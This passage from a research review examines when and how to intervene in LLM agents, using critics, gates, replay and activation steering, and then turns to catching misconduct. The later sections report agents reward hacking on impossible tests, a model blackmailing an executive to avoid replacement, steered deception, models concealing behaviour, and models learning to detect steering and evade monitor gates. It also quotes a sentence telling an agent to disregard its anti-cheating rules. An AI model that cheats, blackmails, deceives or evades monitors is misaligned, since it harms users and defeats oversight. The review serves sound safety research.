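No version helped on the first two benchmarks, and MiniMax lost at least 25 points on each. The only clear gain was for Qwen on the household chores, which it nearly always failed without help.

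In one batch of 100 HotpotQA questions with Qwen, interventions triggered by a good critic did more harm than good. Without help, 42 runs failed and 58 succeeded. The intervention rescued 7 of the 42 (17%) and ruined 11 of the 58 (19%). At those rates, intervening helps only when more than 53% of runs would otherwise fail, well above the 42% in this batch. The critic interrupted 78 runs at least three times, and at least 36 of those would have succeeded without help. A high area under the curve doesn't guarantee that healthy runs stay below the level that triggers an intervention.

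The critic's choice of when to interrupt also contributed little. Qwen scored 51.0% with the standard trigger level and 49.0% when the software interrupted just as often but at random. With only 100 questions, that difference could be due to chance.

In every ruined run, the unaided agent had reached the right answer at step 0 or step 1. Asked for the Cantonese slang term that can mean both "ghost man" and a Westerner, the unaided agent immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo". With the critic running, the agent was interrupted three times, became less certain, and finally answered in Chinese characters, which didn't match the expected term. Another agent immediately identified the *Roseanne* star who appears in *Scream 2*, but an interruption led it to search, the search triggered another interruption, and it ran out of steps without answering. In MiniMax's HotpotQA runs, the share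 that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend allowing no intervention before step 2, which they found recovers 2 to 3 points. This is sensible for question answering, because the rule leaves quick, easy questions alone, and the agents in these examples were about to submit a correct answer. It doesn't show that intervening early in a long run is harmful. On the household chores, where almost nothing succeeds immediately, delaying intervention removed the benefit. When the software could intervene only after step 5, Qwen scored 4.3% with undone actions and 5.8% with warnings, no better than the 5.8% it scored alone.

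The same delay on HotpotQA left Qwen at 53.0%, still 4 points below its unaided score. If all the harm came from runs that finish by step 1, delaying the intervention until after step 5 should have removed it, so either some harm comes later or the remaining difference is noise.

Vasudev and colleagues propose that developers pilot 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the intervention, to estimate p, r and d before deploying it. Their own pilot used 50 household chores with Qwen. About 89% of the runs failed, r was about 12% and d was about 56%, which puts the threshold at 82% and predicts a small gain. On the full set of 202 chores, the best version gained 2.8 points (one-sided p = 0.014).

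One successful prediction is modest support, and a pilot this small estimates d poorly. With a success rate near 11%, 50 chores contain only five or six successes per pass, so one more ruined run would move d by almost 20 points. The paper's pooled counts for HotpotQA and GAIA also conflict with its scores. They list 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM, which would be a large gain, but GLM never scored above its unaided level on either benchmark. The counts for the batch of 100 are consistent.

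If a perfect gate interrupted only runs that were going to fail, d would no longer matter and the gain would be p·r. On HotpotQA, that gain would have been only 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the model. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points. Both figures assume perfect knowledge of which runs fail, but choosing between finished runs can't disturb a run in progress.

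### What a second attempt changes by itself

An agent that fails a task on its first attempt may, like some of the wandering agents, solve it on the second with no help. This affects r and d because both are calculated by comparing two attempts.

For Qwen on HotpotQA, picking the better of two runs raised the score from 57% to 68%. If both runs were unaided, as the description suggests, the first failed and the second succeeded on about 11 tasks out of 100. By symmetry, the first succeeded and the second failed on about 11 others. An intervention that did nothing would therefore appear to rescue about 11 runs out of 100 and ruin about 11 others.

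Those imaginary rates, r = 11/43 (26%) and d = 11/57 (19%), give a threshold of 43%. This equals the failure rate because an intervention with no effect breaks even. The 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions in Qwen's batch are within the range that chance could produce, but MiniMax's collapse is far outside it.

The average change in success is still a fair measure of the intervention because chance recoveries and chance disruptions cancel out, but they inflate the separate recovery and disruption rates. A developer who sees 11 ruined runs may therefore blame the intervention for failures that would also have occurred on a rerun without it.

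*ReplayRCA* (2026) tests a replacement action against a control. The software restores the environment to its state just before a chosen step, executes the replacement action, and lets the agent continue alone. It then restores the same state, replays the agent's original action, and again lets the agent continue alone. The difference between the two outcomes is the effect of the replacement. This only works where the software can reproduce every earlier observation exactly, which is easy in a simulated environment and hard on a live website.

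### Intervening at every step of a recorded run

With replay, researchers can also test every moment in a run, not only those a gate selects. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, did this for 1,864 recorded runs by two open-weight agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on tasks from ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld. At every step except the last, they replayed the run to that point, inserted a message, and let the agent finish. This produced a table of about 82,000 outcomes.

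The study tested four kinds of message to the agent: its own reflection on its progress, a critique from a checker that had inspected the environment, the next action chosen by a stronger model, and advice based on failures in earlier tasks. All four are text, so the study doesn't directly show when to change activations.

Every kind of message lowered the scores of successful runs. On AppWorld, a message at a random step lowered their average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this drop probably comes from making a second attempt, because a run that already has full marks can only stay level or fall. Still, Qwen fails only 34.5% of AppWorld tasks, so by the break-even rule, an intervention that ruins 32% of its successful runs would have to rescue 61% of the failing ones to offset the loss.

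Li and colleagues then tested whether a gate could use the model's uncertainty to time interventions. They computed 14 measures of uncertainty from the model's token probabilities. Combined, these measures separated failing AppWorld runs from successful ones moderately well, with an area under the curve of 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen.

The measures that best detected failing runs were no better than the others at finding the steps within those runs where an intervention helped, and in Qwen they tended to be worse (the rank correlation between the two abilities was −0.41 in Qwen and −0.12 in Gemma). The most consistent guide to these steps was the probability the model gives when asked whether its own step is correct. That probability was among the weakest detectors of failure in Gemma, and in Qwen it tended to rate successful runs as more likely to fail. Even for finding helpful steps,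 it ranked the steps of a typical run only slightly better than chance, with a median rank correlation of 0.15 for the advice based on earlier failures.

Looking for the agent's mistake doesn't help much in choosing when to intervene, either. In Gemma's recoverable AppWorld runs, the first step that a judge marked as wrong was usually in the last third of the run, while the steps where a message helped most were in the middle. Messages sent at steps judged wrong helped less than messages sent at steps judged correct. A plausible reason is that a visible error often results from something the agent overlooked earlier, such as a requirement it never checked.

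The best step also depends on the kind of message. Within a failing run, how well a step suited one of the four kinds was only weakly related to how well it suited another, with average correlations between 0.02 and 0.19. A developer who finds a good step for a warning therefore can't assume it is also a good step for a critique or a steering vector.

Li and colleagues used the table to train a gate called VoS, which uses all 14 measures to predict at each step how much a message would change the final score. In the main tests, it intervenes at most once per run. To protect healthy runs, they gave the gate a harm budget. They found the highest gain the gate predicted at any step of each successful training run, and set the trigger level so that only a chosen share of those runs, between 5% and 30%, would exceed it. During live runs, the gate also does not intervene in the first two steps.

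The last column subtracts what the agent gained when the software merely rewound it to the same step and added no message:

| Benchmark | Agent | No intervention | With the gate | Gain beyond rewinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Gemma-4-31B | 69.0% | 73.6% | 5.1 points |
| AppWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 65.5% | 66.6% | −0.1 points |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4-31B | 74.5% | 82.6% | 4.9 points |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 52.5% | 71.1% | 15.7 points |

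Qwen's small gain on AppWorld disappears with this control. The other three gains remain, although about 3 of the 8 points for Gemma on ALFWorld came from the second attempt.

Choosing which runs to interrupt mattered most where interruptions did harm. Intervening once in every AppWorld run lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points. When the researchers removed the limit on how many healthy runs the gate could interrupt, the gain shrank in nine of twelve settings. They also tried up to five messages per run. For every method that helped at all, a single message achieved at least 70% of the best gain, which is good evidence for brief intervention, at least with text.

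The drawback is that training the gate requires rerunning the agent from every step to build a table of replayed outcomes for each benchmark, agent and kind of message.

### Waiting for the agent to recover

An agent may notice and fix its own mistake. If it does so within a step or two, an intervention risks disruption and brings little benefit.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 1,259 recorded runs by agents that operate desktop applications or websites, and marked 1,403 errors in them. Two language models proposed the labels and three researchers checked each one. They counted an error as resolved when the record showed that the obstacle was gone, whether or not the agent said it had noticed.

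Without help, agents resolved 54.8% of their errors on the desktop tasks, in a median of two steps, and 32.8% on the web tasks, in a median of three. Some recoveries took much longer, up to 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web. Newer models recovered more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 45.6% of its desktop errors, Kimi K2.5 resolved 60.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 65.9%.

The medians cover only errors that the agents resolved, so they don't mean that an agent that makes an error will probably recover within two steps. But they do allow a rough estimate of the benefit of waiting before intervening. Of 100 desktop errors, about 55 end in recovery, and at least half of those, about 27, are over within two steps. Of the remaining 73 errors, 45 will never resolve on their own. Waiting two steps therefore raises the share of interrupted agents that need help from 45% to about 62%.

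Whether that is worth the delay depends on the threshold. If r is 0.4 and d is 0.1, intervention already pays at 20%, and waiting only postpones it. With a threshold of 53%, like Qwen's on HotpotQA, acting at once would do harm on average and acting two steps later would help. (This treats a local error as if it decided the whole run, and it assumes the intervention works as well after the delay.)

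That last assumption may not hold. LoopRoute had fewer successes when it waited for a fourth attempt, and some errors can't be undone.

Predicting whether an error will persist could replace some of the waiting. Duan, Jia and colleagues trained a classifier called ReCoF to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent will resolve it, based on the goal and up to five recent steps. In the desktop tasks, about 39% of 238 test errors were never resolved (reconstructed from the published percentages). Among the errors that ReCoF predicted would persist, 70% to 72% did, depending on the model. A gate that used ReCoF could act immediately and still have a higher p than one that waits two steps, but it would miss between 25% and 41% of the errors that needed help.

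Leaving errors alone may also help agents handle later ones. When an agent had already recovered from one error, it resolved 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. The researchers suggest that agents learn from their own recoveries within a run, but the comparison can't establish this, because an error that an agent fixes once may simply be an easy kind of error.

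Resolving only some errors helped little. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they resolved every error, 18.0% where they resolved some, and 20.6% where they resolved none. One remaining error is often enough to make a run fail, so a gate shouldn't become less likely to intervene because the agent has just resolved another error.

No one intervened in any of these runs, so the study measures the chance that an agent will need help, but not r or d. A test proposed in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* would measure both. Researchers would first identify which unassisted runs recover after going off course. They would then apply the same edit to matched runs that recover and runs that don't, and count the damage separately for the runs that recover.

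### Timing a change to the activations

Most of the evidence on when to change a language model's activations comes from single answers to mathematics problems, and it favours acting early. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, steering during only the first or second phase of a solution often had more effect than steering during a later one. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a feature that makes Llama-3.1-8B reason step by step raised accuracy on GSM8K more when applied early. Late steering may come after the model has in effect chosen its answer. Without steering, some answers are only about three tokens long, which leaves almost no room to intervene late.

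*Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) relates the timing of an edit to the error rather than to the start of the answer. It found that edits work best when a reasoning error begins and become less effective once the model has built on the error.

This is consistent with the harm at steps 0 and 1. An early push in a mathematics solution moves the model toward better reasoning before it has settled on an answer. The interrupted question-answering agents already had the right answer when they received a message that they were probably about to fail. In both cases, the effect depends on whether the agent has made its decision yet and whether that decision is a good one.

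In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for the point at which an agent settles. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and compared the activations between runs. By step 4, questions with similar activations across runs also tended to have runs of similar length. Much of this association came from runs that had retrieved the same documents. Similar activations didn't mean the answer was correct, since agents that were consistently wrong could have activations as similar across runs as agents that were right.

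They then tried steering on five questions. They built a direction at step 4, layer 40, by subtracting the activations for questions with variable runs from those for questions with stable, accurate runs, and added it at a strength of 1.5. On two questions, the number of steps became much less variable, and its standard deviation divided by its mean fell from 0.31 to 0.18 on one and from 0.27 to 0.12 on the other. On the remaining three, variability stayed the same or rose slightly, and the steering sometimes disrupted the agent's reasoning.

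Mehta and Datta suggest that the steering vector may have acted too late. A written instruction at step 3 to commit to a strategy reduced variability by 28% compared with a neutral text of the same length. Compared with no added text, the reduction was 15% and not statistically clear, and accuracy didn't improve. The instruction and the vector also differed in more than timing, since the vector acted at a single layer.

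A test with only five questions gives little evidence about when to steer. Its result also calls for caution because the test tried to make the agent settle on an answer, while an agent that has settled on a wrong answer needs to reconsider it. Nobody seems to have applied the same steering vector at different steps of a long agent run and compared the final results, as Li and colleagues did with messages.

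### How long to push: evidence from robots

Robotics researchers have tested the duration of interventions more closely. Their models, called vision-language-action policies, turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. A small disturbance moves the arm, which changes the next image, so errors can build up in ways that have no exact counterpart in a coding agent.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, suppressed one internal feature of a policy called π0.5 for different parts of a task. They used 12 simulated tasks with 15 starting positions each, all of which the policy could complete when left alone. These are the shares it still completed:

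| When they suppressed the feature | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The last 10 steps | 83.9% |
| The last 30 steps | 71.1% |
| 30 earlier steps | 58.3% |
| The whole run | 16.7% |
| A random feature, last 30 steps | 91.7% |

The experiment measures only d, because every run would have succeeded without intervention. The value of d depends heavily on duration. Suppression throughout the run reduced success to zero in 10 of the 12 tasks and had no effect in the other two. If a correction did as much damage as suppression did and had a recovery rate of 0.4, its threshold would be 29% when applied for the ten-step window and 68% when applied for the whole run.

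The comparison between early and late windows is less reliable. Jin and colleagues chose the earlier window because the feature was most active then, so suppressing it there was also a bigger change. Results also differed between tasks. In one task, the policy never succeeded after the earlier suppression but succeeded in 46.7% of runs after the later one. In another, it succeeded in 80.0% of runs after the earlier suppression and 33.3% after the later one.

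*SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the timing of steering meant to help the agent. For each task, the method uses 24 recorded runs to identify the internal feature whose rises and falls best separate successes from failures. Two gates control the steering during a new run. The support gate stays closed until the feature's history can be compared reliably with the recorded runs, and the failure gate opens when that history looks more like the failures than the successes. The software then raises or lowers the feature by the amount expected to bring it closest to the successful pattern.

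They ran π0.5 on eight simulated tasks, 200 times each per setting:

| Setting | Average success |
|---|---|
| No steering | 23.6% |
| Steering without gates | 22.4% |
| Steering after a fixed delay of 10 decisions | 24.6% |
| Steering after a fixed delay of 20 decisions | 24.9% |
| Failure gate only | 23.1% |
| Support gate only | 29.9% |
| Both gates | 36.1% |

Without gates, the same kind of steering did not help, and adding a fixed delay made little difference. With both gates, it raised success by 12.5 points. The failure gate did not help on its own, probably because a few decisions give too little history to tell a failing run from one that is going well. The support gate therefore acts as a minimum-step rule, but the wait depends on the evidence in each run instead of a fixed count.

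## Correcting cheating, deception and unsafe actions

A monitor has many chances to notice that an agent is stuck, but it may have only one chance to catch misconduct. An agent can email a client's records to the wrong address in a single tool call, and a gate that reads only completed calls triggers an intervention after the email has been sent.

A late alarm matters more when the act can't be reversed. If a coding agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes, the scaffold can restore the file from a snapshot, and the damage is small as long as nobody has relied on the result. A snapshot can't undo a payment, a leaked password or a message that someone has read, so those acts have to be corrected before the call runs. This doesn't always require access to activations, because the scaffold receives every tool call as text before running it. It can hold irreversible calls until a person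 or a second model approves them, and run the rest immediately. But the reviewer still has to understand what the call will do, and a one-line command can run a script that does almost anything.

The stakes also change the break-even rule, which treats one rescued run as worth one ruined run. Suppose preventing a harmful act is worth C times as much as keeping a healthy run on course. Intervening then pays when

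p > d / (C·r + d)

With the earlier example's recovery rate of 0.4 and disruption rate of 0.1, raising C to 100 lowers the threshold from 20% to about 0.25%. A gate for payments could therefore be worth having even if only one alarm in 400 were correct, but a gate for loops with that record would not be.

### Signs that come before the act

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To get a vector for each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write stories about characters who feel that emotion, averaged its activations over those stories, and subtracted the average across emotions. The vectors describe patterns in the activations and don't imply that the model feels anything.

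Anthropic's summary of its work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Activation along the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only for the numbers in the tests, and fell once the shortcut had passed.

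Steering showed that these patterns influence cheating as well as accompany it. Across similar tasks, adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less. Subtracting "calm" raised cheating about as much as adding "desperate" did, but it also led the model to write outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When "desperate" was added, the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, so a monitor that checked for agitated language would have missed the cheating.

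The same vectors affected blackmail. An early version of the model, playing an email assistant about to be replaced, blackmailed an executive in 22% of runs. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. The "anger" vector also raised it at moderate strength, but at high strength the model revealed the executive's affair to the whole company, which would look like an improvement if only blackmail attempts were counted.

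Anthropic suggests treating a spike in one of these emotion vectors as an early warning to check the output more closely. The gate would have to read the activations repeatedly, because the vectors reflect the emotion relevant to the current or next few words rather than a lasting mood.

A worrying internal state doesn't always lead to a harmful act. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained versions of a Qwen model on different mixtures of harmless text and examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task). They ran these versions as agents in a household simulator with extra actions, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. The version trained only on reward hacking had the highest average score on an internal monitor (0.97) but exploited the scoring in only 1.9% of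 steps. A version trained on a mixture averaged 0.89 and exploited the scoring in 45.0% of steps. A threshold on the monitor's score would have interrupted the first version more often, although the second cheated far more.

The monitor could still warn of exploits one step ahead. When Wilhelm and Kao used activations alone to flag the riskiest 20% of steps, they caught 68% of the exploits that followed. But exploits followed only 2.5% of all steps, so only about one flag in twelve preceded an exploit.

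Building such a monitor usually requires examples of the model misbehaving. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, instead had another language model write imitation transcripts. In some, the programmer exploits a flaw in the grading software, while in others the programmer considers the exploit and rejects it, or never thinks of it. The researchers ran the transcripts through GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never cheated on these problems, and trained a monitor on its activations. They then applied the unchanged monitor to a further-trained version of the model that often cheated.

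On 553 answers from that version, the monitor flagged every cheating answer and 14 classed as honest by the labelling rules. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about an exploit. The activations also began shifting toward patterns associated with cheating before the first token labelled as cheating, which leaves a little time to intervene.

### Predicting cheating without controlling it

The forum post *Emotion steering moves cheat* carried the emotion experiments over to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. The prompt says that the model has failed seven times to fix an impossible test and faces shutdown if the eighth attempt fails. It also offers a forbidden way out, which differs between versions of the task. The author steered with a combined "calm and confident" vector, at up to 15% of the typical length of h. These are the shares of answers that cheated, with 50 answers in each cell:

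| Forbidden way out | Vector subtracted (15%) | No steering | Vector added (5%) | Vector added (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a variable that fakes a pass | 4% | 26% | 31% | 44% |
| Copy a cached answer | 0% | 46% | 4% | 8% |
| Send a server a false report of success | – | 56% | – | 43% |

In the first row, steering toward "calm and confident" increased cheating and steering away from it reduced cheating, which contradicts the result for Claude. Steering with "calm" alone at the highest strength gave a cheating rate of 22%. In the second row, steering in either direction nearly stopped the cheating, so the effect may come from disrupting the model rather than from the emotion.

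The author then trained probes to recognise cheating from the activations during an answer, and suppressed the probes' directions at every token of new answers. In five of six tests, the cheating rate moved by no more than 10 percentage points. In the sixth, it fell by 30 points according to one AI judge, but the other judge didn't confirm this. Each test had only 30 to 50 answers, so a single test could have missed a 20-point effect.

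Another set of probes, which read the activations before the answer began, shows how tests can overstate a gate's performance. Their area under the curve was 0.80 to 0.90 when the test data came from the same steering conditions and tasks as the training data, but fell to about chance when the author left a whole condition out of training. The probes had apparently learned to tell the conditions apart, which helped because some conditions produced more cheating than others.

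A third direction, derived from stories about AI agents acting with and without authorisation, did control cheating. In one version of the task, subtracting it cut the cheating rate from 65% to 20%, and adding it raised the rate to 72%, with 100 answers at each steering strength.

The author concludes that adding a vector works and suppressing a probe's direction doesn't, whatever the source of the vector. The experiments don't show whether the operation or the source made the difference, because the vectors that worked all came from stories and the ones that failed all came from probes. The author didn't test this directly by suppressing the emotion vector. The two judges agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating (κ = 0.44), and the forum's automatic filter rejected the post under its rule against AI-written text.

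A monitor that predicts cheating can also be used to control it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu steered their model by moving its activations in the direction that lowers the monitor's score. Detected cheating fell from 37.5% of answers to none, and every answer that had passed the tests honestly still did. However, more answers ended without a solution, which could cause an agent to stall.

### Brief, selective and constant steering against the same cheating

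No study appears to have compared steering for a few tokens after a sign of cheating with applying the same steering at every token. The closest comparisons vary either the steering's duration or its trigger.

*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, varies the duration. It uses ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so that any solution that passes has to cheat. The thesis builds a "cheating direction" by contrastive activation addition and subtracts it either only while the model reads its input (prefill) or throughout:

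| Steering | Cheated, all 103 tasks | Solved legitimately, all tasks | Cheated, high-cheating subset | Solved legitimately, high-cheating subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 23.3% | – | – |
| Prefill only | 3.8% | 12.6% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Throughout | 1.0% | 13.5% | 6.3% | 50.0% |

On the full set, the cheating rates correspond to about eight, four and one tasks. The difference between the two kinds of steering could easily be due to chance. Both prevented a few cases of cheating but lost about ten legitimate solutions, which is worthwhile only if cheating is much worse than failing.

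The subset's figures are consistent with only 16 tasks. If that is its size, steering throughout left one cheat and solved three more tasks. The thesis infers that the model commits to cheating mainly while it reads the input. This agrees with Yap's finding that steering the prompt changed whether an agent acted, while steering only the generated tokens didn't. But prefill steering may not be brief in a long run, because every new tool result is also input and the vector could be applied again at each turn. It also follows a fixed schedule rather than being triggered by a sign of trouble.

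Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, varied the gate instead. Their agent, Qwen3.5-27B, worked on ImpossibleBench tasks for up to 120 turns. They built a direction v, with length 1, by contrasting passages where the agent cheats with passages where it refuses to. They then compared the usual constant push with a one-sided cap, which acts only on tokens above a threshold τ:

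h ← h − max(0, v·h − τ)·v

If τ is −4, a token at 3 along the cheating direction moves back by 7, and a token at −6 stays where it is. A constant push of −4 moves both by 4. Meek and colleagues also tested a set of written rules against cheating, placed in the system prompt. They ran 30 tasks twice in each setting, and gave the agent the original, solvable versions of the tasks as a check on its ability:

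| Setting | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −4 | 5% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Constant push of −2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Constant push of −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Constant push of −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
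| Constant push of −8 | 0% | 77% | 70% |
| Written rules | 2% | 78% | 77% |

The cap showed no clear advantage. Both methods eliminated cheating at some settings, and the differences in solve rate could be due to chance, since each rate has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The study's best result came from constant steering with a different vector, which Meek and colleagues found by direct optimisation. At a dose of 16, the agent never cheated, submitted honestly in 92% of runs and solved 82% of the original tasks.

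This is the strongest evidence so far that always-on steering can suppress misconduct in a long agent run without obvious damage. One reason may be that Meek and colleagues steered only the agent's reasoning tokens, at one layer. The vector never acted directly on the tokens of a tool call, where a formatting error does the most harm. In the thesis, steering had to cover several layers at once, which may partly explain why it did more damage. But 60 runs are too few to rule out a loss of several points, and the cap acts on every reasoning token above the threshold, so it isn't a brief intervention.

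The direction also combines refusing to cheat with submitting, because passages where the agent refuses often come just before it submits its failing solution. Steering away from cheating therefore also pushes the agent toward submitting, which is harmless on an impossible task but could make it give up early on a hard, solvable one.

The written rules did as well as most of the steering, but most of their benefit disappeared when Meek and colleagues added one sentence to the user's message telling the agent to disregard any rule that kept it from passing the tests. They present this as a reason to prefer steering, but they didn't test the steered agent with the same sentence.

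Wilhelm and Kao compared constant and gated steering in their household simulator too. Constant steering reduced exploitation the most. Gated steering was less consistent, and they give no rates for it.

### Selective steering toward honesty

Deception is harder to handle by holding tool calls, because the harmful act may be an ordinary sentence in a reply. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) tests whether steering can restore honesty when the system prompt tells the model to deceive. In each of 112 scenarios, the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the prompt tells it to deflect when the affected user asks about the mistake.

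They trained a classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest answers. It supplies a direction v of length 1 and a boundary m. Uniform steering, the always-on kind, ignores the boundary. The two selective methods act only on a token whose position ρ = v·h is below m:

Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP): h ← h + (s − ρ)·v

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP): h ← h + 2α·(m − ρ)·v

StTP moves every token below the boundary m to the same target s. StMP moves each of these tokens in proportion to its distance from the boundary. With α = 1, the token lands at its mirror image on the other side. Suppose m is 2, s is 10 and α is 4, the value Herbster and colleagues used for honesty. A token at 0 moves by 10 under StTP and by 16 under StMP. A token at 1.9 moves by 8.1 under StTP but only 0.8 under StMP.

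That difference matters when the gate opens on harmless text. The table gives honesty on a scale from 0 to 100, as scored by an AI judge, along with accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge:

| Method | Honesty, Llama-3.3-70B | Same, steering only the reply | MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 24 | 82.2% | 31 |
| Uniform | 75 | 38 | about 69% | 80 |
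| StTP | 77 | 42 | 65.8% | 66 |
| StMP | 62 | 42 | 78.9% | 54 |
| No steering, honest prompt | 93 | 93 | – | 94 |

StMP kept most of the model's knowledge but restored the least honesty. StTP restored the most honesty on Llama but reduced MMLU accuracy more than uniform steering did, so adding a gate doesn't guarantee a smaller loss of accuracy. On Llama, many tokens in neutral text fall below the honesty boundary, and StTP applies the full correction to each of them. The correction was also extreme, since its target was 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer.

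Selective steering did better where the two kinds of activation were easier to separate. When the prompt told Llama to be dismissive toward distressed users, StTP raised Llama's compassion score from 25 to 75 and lowered its MMLU score by 4 points. Uniform steering raised compassion to 78 but lowered MMLU by 7 points. StMP raised compassion to 71 with almost no loss on MMLU.

The third column shows that steering the prompt mattered a great deal, so a gate that opens halfway through a run and steers only new tokens may be much weaker than these results suggest. Both selective methods check every token and act whenever they find one below the boundary, so neither is brief. However, both led to less repeated text than uniform steering in conversations of five to ten turns, and StMP led to the least.

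Herbster and colleagues also tried the honesty vector in Among Us, a game in which agents playing impostors lie to the rest of the crew. Steering the two impostors raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. They attribute the gains to honesty because neither method measurably harms ability, but their MMLU result for StTP contradicts this. Some of the StTP gain could come from impostors playing worse in general, so the 80% is the safer estimate of honesty's effect.

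### When the model can detect the push

Researchers also use steering to test models for hidden misconduct. Herbster and colleagues gave an AI investigator access to models trained to conceal a behaviour. The investigator uncovered the behaviour in 42% to 44% of cases without steering and in 83% to 91% when it could steer the models toward honesty. Such tests generally assume that the model can't detect changes to its activations.

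Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) showed in *Steering Awareness* that models can learn to detect activation steering. They fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it represented. The vector was added only at the last token of the prompt. On 121 concepts absent from training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named the concept in 71.2%, with no false alarms on unsteered prompts. Before training, it had detected 7.9%, and none of the other models had exceeded 8.1%.

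The detectors had limits. Gemma 2 9B detected almost nothing below a certain dose and more than 90% of injections at a somewhat higher one. It detected vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those built by the method used in training, but missed nearly all others. The training also reduced Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%.

Detecting the steering didn't help the models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered models toward wrong answers to factual questions, Gemma gave the intended wrong answer 39.6% of the time after the detection training, compared with 14.1% before. Part of the increase arose because untrained models often produced nonsense at high steering strengths, while trained models gave fluent wrong answers. The training also weakened safety behaviour even without steering. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests,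 up from 1%.

These results don't invalidate existing tests, because ordinary models rarely noticed the injections. But evaluators should check whether each model can detect steering, for example by asking it about injections in both steered and unsteered runs. A model that can detect steering could behave well only while being steered, and its behavior in tests would then reveal little about its behavior in use. Making the injection brief wouldn't hide it, since one token was enough for detection.

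Whether a model can detect steering matters less for a correction during a live run, as long as the steering still works. However, triggered steering would reveal to such a model that the gate had just opened, which constant steering wouldn't. If developers kept training the model with the gate in place, the model could learn to avoid the activations that open it.
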